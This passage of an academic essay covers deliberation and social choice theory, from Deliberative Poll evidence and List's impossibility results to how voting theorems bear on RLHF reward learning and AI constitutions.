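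The Condorcet winner also changed, from wind or solar power to conservation. The same thing happened on eight of the thirteen issues, so a majority vote after the discussion would often have had a different result from one held before it.

All thirteen issues, however, had a Condorcet winner even before people talked. Discussion often changed which alternative would win, but it never created a winner where a cycle had prevented one. This fits Mackie's objection that deliberative democrats offer a remedy for a problem that rarely occurs. List and colleagues make a more limited claim, that a higher S protects a group against cycles in a wide range of circumstances, including some that did not arise. That is a reasonable inference from the connection between S and Condorcet winners, but they did not observe discussion ending a cycle.

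### What participants learned

People's rankings could line up without much thought if they only copied the rankings of politicians. To look for signs that participants had done more than that, List and colleagues asked them factual questions before and after the weekend. Scores rose by an average of 22 points out of 100. For the ten issues with enough of these questions, they divided the participants into two groups by final score. S rose by an average of 0.147 among the better informed and 0.052 among the rest, and the better informed had the larger increase on every issue.

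S did not rise overall on the high-salience issues, partly because it rose by 0.081 among the better informed but fell by 0.106 among the others.

In the Australian poll, participants ranked a president elected by the public, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. The order that fitted most people had the elected president in the middle before the weekend and the appointed president in the middle afterwards. The appointed president also replaced the elected one as the Condorcet winner. S rose from 0.793 to 0.878 among the better informed but fell from 0.860 to 0.682 among the less informed. The researchers attribute the fall to many of the less informed keeping rankings that fitted the old order while others moved to the new one. Discussion can therefore lower S when it changes how only some people see an issue.

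The Australian poll also had something close to a control group. Researchers reinterviewed 227 people who had not attended the weekend and interviewed a fresh sample of 3,439 people after the referendum. In both groups, the elected president was still the Condorcet winner and the old order still fitted best. The weekend therefore probably caused the changes among participants.

The link with learning is less certain. Nobody assigned people at random to learn more, and those who ended the weekend well informed may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as their interest in politics. The better informed began with rankings about as orderly as the others', with a gap in S of only 0.026 that later grew to 0.121. But they may still have been more responsive to any discussion.

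### What the polls leave open

Some of the rise in S may have come from people forming a ranking for the first time. In three of the Texas polls, including SWEPCO's, about a third of participants had no single first choice on energy policy before the weekend, and almost all had one afterwards. If none of the people without a first choice fitted the best order, the share who fitted it among those with a first choice fell slightly in all three polls, from 63 percent to 58 percent in SWEPCO's. Helping people form a view is a benefit of discussion, but a different one from bringing conflicting views into line.

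This explanation doesn't account for the increase on tax sharing in New Haven, where 120 of the 132 participants had a first choice at the start. On the same assumption, the share of them who fitted the best order rose from 57 percent to 82 percent. The explanation also doesn't account for the increases on the three sets of energy goals, where nearly everyone had a first choice at the start.

The range of issues was also limited, since nine of the thirteen concerned electricity in Texas. The researchers themselves classified the issues by salience and judged how natural each order was, although participants' scores on the factual questions broadly supported the salience ratings. A Deliberative Poll combines reading, small-group discussion, expert answers and casual conversation, so comparing participants' answers before and after cannot show which of these had an effect.

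An experiment within the New Haven poll helped separate the effect of discussion from that of reading at home. Half the participants discussed the airport first and tax sharing second, and the other half discussed them in the opposite order. If people had changed their minds while reading at home, both halves would have changed before either discussion began. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues published the analysis in 2010. As List and colleagues summarize it, S for tax sharing rose largely or entirely while each half was discussing that subject. There was little change on the airport.

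This is good evidence that the discussions on site, not the briefing materials or conversations beforehand, brought the rankings closer to one order. But it comes from a single issue with an unusually natural order. The discussions also included both small groups and sessions with experts, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done as well by talking among themselves. It also cannot show whether they had come to agree on a dimension, because S is calculated from their rankings, not their reasons.

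### Simulated discussions

Computer models let researchers vary one feature of a discussion at a time, but they leave out most of what happens in a real one. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) used such a model and found only partial support for the view that rational discussion leads to meta-agreement, then to single-peaked rankings, and so to consistent majorities.

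In their model, participants take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, everyone else may move to a ranking between their own and the one they have just heard. How far they move depends on their bias toward their own opinion, a number b between 0 and 1. Each person chooses the ranking that makes the following sum as small as possible:

b × (distance from her own ranking)² + (1 − b) × (distance from the announced ranking)²

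A round ends when everyone has spoken once. Nobody gives reasons or learns any facts.

Rafiee Rad and Roy also allowed people to be indifferent between alternatives, which makes single-peaked preferences a less reliable protection against cycles. Suppose nine people agree that gas lies between coal and wind. Four rank coal first and are indifferent between the other two. Three rank gas first, wind second and coal last. Two rank wind first and are indifferent between the other two. Nobody puts gas alone in last place, but coal beats gas by 4 votes to 3, gas beats wind by 3 to 2, and wind beats coal by 5 to 4.

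Ties at the top of a ranking do not cause this problem. Preferences are single-plateaued if people may have several neighboring favorites but like the other alternatives less the farther they are from those favorites on either side. Rafiee Rad and Roy argue that when people can express indifference, consistent majorities depend on this pattern, and that the reasons to expect a meta-agreement to produce single-peaked preferences do not extend to single-plateaued ones. In their simulations, discussion tended to bring preferences closer to single-plateaued. But when participants were strongly biased toward their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them.

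Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, repeated part of this work without ties. Each simulation had 51 participants with random rankings of three alternatives. No cycles remained after discussion if b was below 0.73. One way of measuring the distance between two rankings is based on the number of pairs of alternatives they put in different orders. With this measure, when b was between about 0.73 and 0.85, discussion produced cycles even in groups that had none at the start.

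The schools example shows how this can happen. Suppose 33 members rank the bills x-y-z, 33 rank them y-z-x, 16 rank them z-x-y and 17 rank them z-y-x, which makes y the Condorcet winner. Everyone has a bias of 0.8. A member with the ranking x-y-z speaks first, and the 17 members with the reverse ranking consider how far to move.

| Pairs a z-y-x member reverses | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
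| None | 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 3² | 1.8 |
| One | 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² | 1.6 |
| Two | 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 1² | 3.4 |
| All three | 0.8 × 3² + 0.2 × 0² | 7.2 |

Each of the 17 reverses one pair, moving to either z-x-y or y-z-x. Nobody else moves, because the others disagree with the speaker on at most two pairs, which is too few to move them at a bias of 0.8. The group now has only the three rankings that form the Condorcet paradox, and there is a majority cycle unless all 17 chose y-z-x. Further discussion cannot end the cycle, because no two of the remaining rankings are exact opposites, so nobody moves again.

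The 17 members each made a small concession to a speaker they disagreed with completely, and together these concessions destroyed the majority for y. Their only reason to prefer their new ranking was that it was closer to the speaker's. Sahrani objects that participants in this model have no conception of the problem they are discussing and that the process moves them toward substantive agreement. In the Deliberative Polls, agreement on first choices usually fell while S rose, so people there were probably not just compromising. The simulations are therefore better evidence of the risks of bargaining over rankings than of the risks of discussions in which people learn something.

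Sahrani's own model adds learning, in which participants also exchange estimates of where candidates stand on several policies. This learning can reduce cycles and bring rankings closer to being single-peaked. Sahrani fitted the model's account of how opinions change to data from America in One Room, a large deliberation experiment in the United States, using the 247 of its 523 participants who had answered every question. However, the candidates were simulated, and Sahrani used the same data to fit the model and to check it.

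The model fit the data better when participants' confidence in their own opinions depended on how much others trusted them than when trust depended on knowledge. Sahrani suggests that well-informed people may not be the most persuasive. If so, a discussion could spread a factual mistake and still prevent a cycle. Suppose everyone in the town came to believe, wrongly, that gas was dirtier than coal as well as more expensive. Anyone who cared only about cost and cleanliness would then prefer coal to gas, so nobody would rank gas first and, by Sen's condition, the town could not have a cycle.

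## Impossibility results for deliberation itself

Simulations show what discussion does if people influence one another in a particular way, but a theorem can cover every kind of influence at once. To prove one, a theorist lists conditions that a discussion ought to meet and works out which procedures meet them all. Arrow took this approach to voting, and List later applied it to discussion.

### List's theorem on changing minds

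In *Group communication and the transformation of judgments*, List (2011) models a discussion as a function from the profile people start with to the profile they end with. The model leaves out what anybody said, so it covers a reasoned debate as well as a meeting where everyone copies the chairman. List states his result for yes-or-no judgments, but it also applies to rankings of three or more alternatives. For rankings, the five conditions are as follows.

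| Condition | What it requires | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | People may start with any rankings | Everyone adopts the majority's view on each pair, provided the rankings already fit one order |
| Rationality afterwards | Everyone ends with a complete and consistent ranking | Each person keeps only the preferences that everyone in a fixed group of peers shares |
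| Consensus preservation | If all start with the same ranking, all keep it | Odd procedures, such as everyone reversing her own ranking |
| Minimal relevance | Each person's initial ranking makes a difference to her final ranking in at least one case | Each person copies a fixed opinion leader |
| Pairwise independence | Final preferences between x and y depend only on initial preferences between x and y | Discussions in which people change their minds for connected reasons |

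The only function that meets all five conditions leaves every ranking as it was, so nobody ever changes her mind.

In the proof, each participant has to combine everyone's initial rankings, including her own, into one final ranking. This is Arrow's problem, except that each participant solves it for herself. By a close relative of his theorem, the conditions other than minimal relevance can all hold only if she always copies the same person's initial ranking. Minimal relevance rules out copying somebody else, because her own initial ranking would then never matter, so she must always keep her own.

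If all members in the schools example adopted the majority's preference on each pair, every one of them would prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Deferring to the majority therefore fails here, because it gives each member the group's cyclic preferences. With only two alternatives, no cycle can arise, and deferring to the majority meets all five conditions.

The result is a problem for Elster's hope that discussion would make aggregation unnecessary. If we require discussion to always end in unanimity, and drop minimal relevance but keep the other conditions, everyone must copy the same leader, who is in effect a dictator in Arrow's sense.

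### The price of connected reasons

List thinks we should drop the independence condition. People's opinions are connected, so someone may change her mind about how coal compares with gas because of what she learns about wind. Even in Rafiee Rad and Roy's simulations, where nobody gives reasons, a member might give way on one pair of options only because she disagreed with the speaker about all three pairs.

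One procedure that violates independence is to discuss the pairs in a fixed order, adopt the majority's view on each, and infer whatever follows. In the schools example, members who discuss x against y and then y against z will adopt x over y and y over z. They must then prefer x to z, so everyone ends with the ranking x-y-z, although two thirds of them began by preferring z to x.

This discussion changes minds, but members can exploit it. The second bloc, whose true ranking is y-z-x, has just helped produce its worst outcome. Had it pretended to prefer z to y, the group would have adopted x over y and z over y. That would have left x against z open, and since the majority prefers z, everyone would have ended with z-x-y, which the second bloc likes better. The order of discussion matters too. If the group had started with y against z and then taken z against x, it would have agreed on y.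 List warns that a Rikerian "heresthetician" could exploit this.

He describes the result as a tradeoff between unchanging minds and strategic manipulation. How much manipulation matters depends on whether participants have a motive to lie. List reports research on juries in which members share their evidence before voting. Honesty serves all the jurors if they agree on how much evidence a conviction requires, but it may not if they disagree. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen imagine three jurors who need a unanimous verdict to convict. Two would convict only if all three jurors' evidence points to guilt, while the third would convict if any one juror's does. The third juror's report can affect the verdict only when the other two both have evidence of guilt, and in that case he wants a conviction whatever his own evidence shows. So he does best to always report evidence of guilt. Majority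 rule sometimes removes this kind of incentive, but unanimity seems especially bad at doing so.

List also describes a more attractive procedure without independence, which could explain how discussion produces a meta-agreement. The group finds the order that fits the most members' rankings, and everyone else switches to the nearest ranking that fits it. Suppose 33 members rank the school bills x-y-z, 33 rank them y-z-x, 17 rank them z-y-x and 16 rank them z-x-y. The order x, y, z fits all but the last 16, who each swap x and y to make the whole profile single-peaked. If the first 33 had instead ranked the bills z-x-y, the best-fitting order would have had z in the middle, and the 16 would have kept their ranking. How they finally rank x against y therefore depends on where other people rank z. In the Deliberative Polls, discussion moved rankings only partway toward fitting a single order.

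The theorem's threat to deliberation is limited because it assumes that the rankings people bring to a discussion determine the rankings they leave with. Experts and briefing materials may supply facts that no participant knew. If everyone in a town ranks coal first because they are wrong about the price of wind power, a good discussion should upset that consensus, but consensus preservation forbids this. List considers consensus preservation a mild requirement, and it is mild when participants only exchange the opinions they arrived with.

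### When persuasion backfires

Even if discussion changes minds for good reasons, the vote that follows may respond badly to the change. In *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice* (2023), Adachi, Chung and Kurihara propose a standard for avoiding this, which they call Non-Negative Response toward Democratic Deliberation. If some people move toward others' preferences during the discussion, the vote should not leave all the people who persuaded them worse off than if there had been no discussion.

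Waseda University's *Novel Challenges to the Interaction between “Deliberation” and “Voting”* (2023) illustrates a violation with a town that would have chosen a park but chooses a road after the park's supporters win people over. Instant runoff can produce exactly this result:

| Voters | Ranking before discussion | Ranking after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Park, library, road | Unchanged |
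| 25 | Library, road, park | Unchanged |
| 10 | Library, road, park | Park, library, road |
| 26 | Road, park, library | Unchanged |

Without discussion, the road has the fewest first choices and drops out, and the park beats the library by 65 votes to 35. Suppose instead that the park's 39 supporters first persuade ten of the library's supporters to adopt their ranking. The library then drops out, and its remaining 25 votes go to the road. Because of that persuasion, the road, which the park's supporters rank last, beats the park by 51 to 49.

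Adachi and colleagues prove that this problem extends beyond instant runoff. No voting rule can meet their standard along with two other conditions, Weak Pareto and No Universal Vetoer. Weak Pareto forbids the rule from choosing an alternative when everyone prefers the same other one. No Universal Vetoer limits the power the rule may give any one person. Their standard is weaker than requiring immunity to strategic voting, because every rule with that immunity meets it.

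They examine two ways out. The first is to require Weak Pareto only when everyone has the same first choice. A rule could then keep a default, such as the road, unless all voters ranked another alternative first. But if discussion left half the town favoring the park and half the library, with everyone ranking the road last, the town would still build the road. The second is to ban only outright dictators. The rule would then have to guarantee one person her first or second choice, whatever everyone else preferred, which sacrifices political equality.

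A group may reasonably choose to accept that persuasion will occasionally backfire. The theorem shows that this can happen under any otherwise acceptable rule, not that it happens often. In the example, the park would have won if its supporters had persuaded either eight people or twelve. Few campaigners could predict the result precisely enough to be discouraged from speaking. With only two alternatives, majority rule avoids the problem, since gaining votes can never make an alternative lose.

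### The discursive dilemma

Groups often have to agree on reasons as well as outcomes. Carr, in *Deliberation verses outcome*, describes a college committee that awards a prize to a student if and only if her grades are high enough (p) and her thesis is outstanding (q). Its three members discuss a candidate and reach these judgments:

| Member | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
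| Dean | Yes | No | No |
| Faculty member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member reasons correctly, yet the committee finds that the student meets both criteria and denies her the prize. This problem is called the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, where several judges may have to decide whether a defendant did something, whether his contract prohibited it, and therefore whether he is liable.

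A majority cycle has the same structure. If p stands for "x is better than y", q for "y is better than z" and the last column for "x is better than z", the three members become the three blocs in the schools example. List reports a theorem that generalizes Arrow's to judgments of this kind. Suppose a rule accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, always returns complete and consistent group judgments, preserves full agreement, and decides every proposition by the same method, using only the votes on that proposition. If the propositions are connected, as they are here, the rule must be a dictatorship. Deciding issue by issue therefore avoids Arrow's problem only when the group's answers to some questions do not commit it to answers on others.

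The committee could vote only on p and q and infer the conclusion, which is called a premise-based procedure. The student then gets the prize, although two of the three members think she should not. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on the prize. She loses, and the committee can't offer her a collective reason, because for each criterion a majority thinks she met it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that voting on premises fits deliberative democracy better, since the group then acts on reasons it has accepted. But voting on premises also rewards dishonesty. The dean, who opposes the prize only because of the thesis, could block it by voting no on the grades too.

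Carr shows that rewriting the criteria does not prevent the contradiction. If either good grades or a good thesis were enough, a majority might vote that the student's grades were not good, and a majority that her thesis was not good, yet a majority might still vote to give her the prize. Requiring unanimity on every question would prevent this, but it would tempt the majority to pressure any holdout.

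Any group that adopts principles and applies them later can run into this problem. Suppose three doctors who run a clinic vote on whether patients may see their records (p) and whether a doctor's private notes are part of the record (q). If their judgments match the table, they adopt both principles, which together entitle patients to see the notes. But when a patient asks to see them, two of the three doctors want to refuse, even though none has changed her mind. Those in favor of sharing the notes can truthfully cite the majority votes for the principles, and those against can cite the majority for refusing.

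*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes this connection for AI constitutions, which it treats as collections of judgments about principles and their application. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) argues that people who discuss only principles will probably agree vaguely on ideas that sound good. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) therefore suggests asking participants to decide sample cases under the principles they choose. This could reveal a discursive dilemma, but someone would still have to decide whether the votes on principles or on cases should prevail.

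A settled list of principles doesn't determine how to combine them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used lists of principles to predict which of two AI responses a person had preferred. In one method, a language model read the whole list and chose a response. In another, a model judged which response each principle favored, and the majority of principles decided. With the same principles, the two methods agreed only 73 percent of the time. This is just an analogue of the dilemma, because the votes come from principles rather than people.

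### Groups that become more extreme

The theorems concern what discussion can guarantee. Group polarization is a behavioral pattern in which a group that already leans one way takes a more extreme position after talking. A mildly conservative or mildly progressive group, for example, may become strongly so.

List notes that researchers have observed polarization mainly in groups of like-minded people, unlike the mixed groups in Deliberative Polls. In a like-minded group, most of the arguments people hear support the side they already favor, and few members are inclined to point out the flaws. A random sample usually includes opponents who will point them out. A moderator can make sure those opponents get to speak, and balanced briefing materials supply arguments that nobody in the room has raised. List also cites work by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues suggesting that even like-minded groups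 need not polarize if conditions are good enough.

Avoiding cycles does not prevent polarization. Suppose 30 people in a town favor coal, 41 gas and 30 wind, and all their rankings are single-peaked on the order coal, gas, wind. Gas is the Condorcet winner. The town then splits into two like-minded groups, one worried about cost and the other about pollution, and the supporters of gas switch to coal or wind. Afterwards 51 people rank the options coal-gas-wind and 50 rank them wind-gas-coal. These rankings are still single-peaked, so there is no cycle, but coal now wins and almost half the town gets its last choice.

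### Whether the theorems revive Riker's conclusion

List takes his theorem to show which conditions a discussion can meet together, not that deliberative democracy is impossible. This reading is more clearly right for his theorem than for Arrow's. Independence has some appeal as a requirement for voting rules, but it is a strange ideal for a discussion, where one question often bears on another. In the theorem of Adachi and colleagues, the guarantee that persuasion never backfires is likewise easier to give up than equality or respect for unanimous preferences.

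Discussion can also make some of these difficulties less likely. If people's rankings fit the same ordering of the options before and after they talk, and a group with a shared favorite draws others toward it, the median voter's favorite either stays the same or moves toward the group's. Under majority rule, the group then does not get a worse result by persuading people. This requires agreement on the ordering, which is the kind of agreement van Mill doubted open discussion could secure.

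There are also formal results in favor of deliberation. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2023), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove two jury theorems which suggest that discussion before a vote makes a majority more competent. Without discussion, a vote can overcount widely shared evidence, give too little weight to people with better evidence, and miss conclusions that depend on combining what different people know.

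Riker's premise about manipulation still applies, however, in a different form. When the second bloc misreported its ranking of the school bills, the other members came to sincerely prefer z. A survey can expose a false ballot, but a survey taken after this discussion would find that the other members sincerely held the rankings they reported. Evidence of the manipulation would have to come from the discussion itself, or from other groups that had discussed the same bills in a different order. If those groups reached the same result, the order probably did not decide it. As with strategic voting, how much this supports Riker depends on how common such manipulation is.

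## Whether the voting theorems apply to AI behavior norms

Discussion seldom ends in agreement, so a company that builds one chatbot for millions of people has to combine views that still conflict. In an early paper on this problem, *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) concluded from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique democratic rule for combining the human judgments that developers use in training. He also concluded, from a theorem of Amartya Sen's about individual rights, that no democratic method can align a system with all its users, that is, make it act on the intentions and values of all of them. Whether Arrow's theorem applies depends on what counts as the alternatives, the voters and the collective choice.

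### What the raters choose between

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider what the alternatives in a vote could be. They could be complete AI models, but each is a setting of an enormous number of parameters, and nobody could rank those. They could also be the possible answers to one request, or mixtures of answers, since a chatbot can answer the same request differently each time. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), this gap between parameters and a short list of options makes classical results difficult to apply to AI.

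The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses answers. A rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, the developer fits a reward model, a program that scores any answer. Further training then makes the chatbot favor answers with high scores. Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

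chance of preferring a to b = e^score(a) / (e^score(a) + e^score(b)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 percent of the time. The raters are the voters, and their collective choice is a set of scores that ranks every answer.

### Arrow's conditions

In one of Mishra's examples, 30 percent of raters rank three answers 1-2-3, 45 percent rank them 2-3-1, and 25 percent rank them 3-1-2. Plurality picks answer 2 and instant runoff picks answer 1, though his text seems to swap the two winners. He infers that two developers whose raters give the same rankings could end up with different systems. This is fair, but it is Riker's first premise, not Arrow's theorem. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions also omits universal domain. Without that condition, majority voting in pairs can meet all the others.

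A developer has some reason to accept universal domain, because it cannot know beforehand how raters will rank answers to millions of different requests. Arrow had this kind of situation in mind. But most raters will prefer a correct sum to a wrong one, and if they disagree only about how cautious an answer should be, their rankings may be single-peaked.

The developer has less need for a complete collective ranking, because the chatbot only has to give an answer. However, Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner. They conclude that a method based on rankings must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. RLHF does weaken independence, so Arrow's theorem does not make RLHF impossible, but it does show what kind of defect to look for.

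### One model for everybody

Mishra's claim that no system can be aligned with everybody rests on Sen's theorem. Suppose Ann and Bob share an assistant that can swear to Ann only, to Bob only, or to neither. Ann dislikes swearing but would rather put up with it herself than let Bob enjoy it, so she ranks the options neither, Ann, Bob. Bob likes swearing but thinks Ann needs it more, so he ranks them Ann, Bob, neither. If each decides about their own conversations, the assistant will swear to Bob only, even though both would rather it swore to Ann only.

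Sen proved that no rule can always respect such rights for two or more people and also respect unanimous preferences. (Mishra's own example, about how a chatbot should describe a political party, does not produce the conflict. One of its three answers respects both people's rights, and no other answer is better for both.)

Ann and Bob's preferences conflict only because they care about each other's conversations; if each cared only about their own, separate settings would satisfy them both. Mishra's recommendation to build systems for particular groups is therefore sensible when an answer affects only the person who asked for it, but it does not help with a request for instructions to build a weapon. Conitzer and colleagues add that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily or conflict with one another, and that a national government may need one system for all its citizens. In *AI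 Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) would apply firm limits on safety, legality and privacy before deciding whether to personalize an answer or present several positions.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

RLHF aggregates preferences even if nobody has chosen a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when raters differ in ways the training data do not record, such as income or values, standard reward learning ranks answers as the Borda count does.

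This is because the fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from the effect of a small penalty on extreme scores. An answer with more total wins therefore gets a higher score, and the Borda count measures total wins across all pairs.

The 100 voters from the discussion of single-peaked preferences can also be treated as raters of three answers. Fifty-one rank the answers A-B-C, 35 rank them B-C-A and 14 rank them C-B-A. If every rater compares every pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits as follows.

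| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51% | 38.5% |
| A against C | 51% | 63.5% |
| B against C | 86% | 73.5% |

The totals match, with 102 wins for A, 135 for B and 63 for C. But the scores put B first and predict that most raters prefer B to A, although 51 of the 100 prefer A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes testing whether a system returns the answer a majority likes best. RLHF fails that test here. B is still a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last and 49 people rank A last. However, a developer that used the Borda count without meaning to has not made that argument for B.

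The result also depends on which answers the raters see. Without C, A wins by 51 to 49. With C included, A wins by 202 points to 184 for B if the raters also see a slightly worse copy of A and all rank it just below the original. Conitzer and colleagues consider this weakness important because a chatbot often produces nearly identical answers.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a model that can assign any score to each answer. Real reward models have limited data and score new answers by their similarity to old ones, so they can only approximate the Borda count.

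Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that unrecorded differences matter in practice. They used a dataset in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 3.7 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness choices and 25.1 percent for one trained on both. Estimating a range of scores for each answer and ranking by the low end reduced the 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent. The conflict was between two instructions to raters, not two groups of people, but training would combine the choices of two groups in the same way.

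### Cycles among answers

A reward model gives each answer a score, and scores cannot form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. Mishra gives an example of a cycle, in which 55 percent prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1.

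Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem by not using scores. It estimates how often people prefer each answer to each other answer, and trains the chatbot to give a mixture of answers that no single answer would beat on average. In Mishra's example, the chatbot would give answer 1 in 50 percent of cases, answer 2 in 40 percent and answer 3 in 10 percent. This method corresponds to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends. Leaving the choice to chance is less objectionable here than in an election, because a chatbot already varies its answers.

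Liu and colleagues hope that such mixtures will preserve minority views, but they also prove that the method gives a mixture only when there is no Condorcet winner. With the 100 raters, it would always give A, the last choice of 49 people. Even a large minority is therefore represented only if majority preferences happen to cycle.

Liu and colleagues argue that cycles are almost certain. In their model, each rater's ranking is random, but some answers may be more appealing than others. With three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. With three raters and limited differences in appeal, multiplying the number of answers by a hundred makes a Condorcet winner roughly ten times less likely. For a fixed list of answers with unequal appeal, adding raters makes cycles less likely, as adding voters does in large electorates. A cycle also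 does little harm if it is among answers that nobody would want to give.

There is little evidence from real preferences. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between answers from two AI models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found a Condorcet winner among a selection of the site's models, although the votes failed stricter tests of consistency. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found a cyclic component in the site's votes that exceeded sampling noise, so no set of scores could reproduce the sizes of the majorities. This can happen without a majority cycle, as it does with the 100 raters. Xing attributes such patterns to raters noticing some differences between answers more easily than others.

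Both results concern whole AI models, not rival answers to one request. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, came closer to studying rival answers by having panels of five professional designers rank four AI-generated images for each prompt. They tested the designers' agreement, the size of the majorities and the presence of cycles. On each of nine criteria, at least two of these tests distinguished the designers' rankings from random ones. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested a method that tolerates cycles, but the researchers had built those cycles by judging each pair of answers on a different quality.

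Some developers replace human raters with AI judges, which may not have consistent rankings to combine. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that the preferences of a single AI judge formed a cycle in 4.7 to 15.3 percent of tests, depending on the judge.

### Strength of preference

Arrow's theorem does not cover rules that use ratings comparable between people, but the comparisons in RLHF contain less information than full rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Suppose 80 of 100 students slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income families, and the other 20 need to know about it. If leaving it out is worth one point to each of the 80 and including it is worth ten points to each of the 20, including it does more good, with a total of 200 points against 80. The comparisons show only that 80 students preferred one answer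 and 20 the other, and they would be the same if including the grant were worth just one point to each of the 20. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always identify which answer has the higher average value.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can cost. They give each answer a value between 0 and 1 for each person. A method's distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. A number β measures how reliably people choose what is better for them. At β = 5, someone choosing between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, the distortion of any method is still at least

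(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. No method can then guarantee more than about 40 percent of the achievable average.

Some methods do worse than others, especially when the developer limits how far training may move the chatbot from its original behavior, as developers usually do.

| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any bound under some ways of choosing pairs |
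| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |

These are worst cases, not measurements of real chatbots. They also assume that one person's 0.8 means the same as another's, which Arrow doubted. On that assumption, they favor Nash learning, even though it would choose A for the 100 raters.

Asking for ratings would supply some of the missing information but would reward exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. The first rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. The median would stay at 6, but it doesn't reflect how strongly she objects.

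### Choosing a rule and justifying it

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose an aggregation rule openly. In one proposal, a jury ranks the answers to each request, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model is trained on the result. In another, the developer models how different kinds of people would rate each answer and holds a simulated vote among them. Conitzer and colleagues expect open aggregation to be fairer, overlook less and be more widely accepted. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, extend the approach to earlier decisions, such as whether to build a system at all and which data to use. They acknowledge that formal rules cannot replace finding and empowering marginalized groups.

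Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that a good rule is not enough to give the public authority over AI norms. They treat RLHF as a way to put norms into a system, which leaves open who should choose the norms. The distinction is useful, but it does not make RLHF neutral. Even if a legitimate public body supplied the 100 raters' rankings, the training would still have to choose between A and B.

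A common argument for public control is that a developer who imposes its own values on users coerces them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that an assistant that refuses to buy meat does not coerce users who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop, though it might if everyone had to shop through it. Advocates of democratic control must also show that such coercion would be wrong, that a public decision would justify it, and that experts could not prevent it by other means, such as keeping several systems available. Even then, they must justify the democratic procedure itself to people who may reasonably reject it. Riker raised the same difficulty about institutions. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment with public participation and safeguards against monopoly.

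### Which of Riker's premises carry over

Riker's first premise, that the same preferences can produce different winners under different voting rules, applies to AI almost unchanged. With the same 100 raters, RLHF produces B and Nash learning produces A, and the raters' rankings don't show which answer they want as a group. His premise about cycles is weaker here, because nobody has shown that majorities often cycle over answers people care about, and a chatbot can vary its answers or adapt to the user.

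Agenda control does apply to AI norms, since adding a copy of A or removing C changes the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences, though that does not establish how often they do.

Riker's fourth premise is that nobody can tell whether any of this has affected the result. Whether that is true here depends on what the developer records and publishes. Pooled comparisons that cover every pair are enough to check the Borda count against pairwise majority. Checking plurality would require each rater's first choice, and checking instant runoff would require their lower choices too. Outsiders can't make any of these checks without the data, but if developers disclosed their voting rule, as Mishra proposes, outsiders would at least know what to check.

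## How the counting rule shapes an AI constitution drawn from public input

In 2023 the AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, asked about a thousand Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. They called their method Collective Constitutional AI. They published the data and their method of counting the votes, so outsiders can see where the counting rule affected the resulting constitution.

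### From votes to principles

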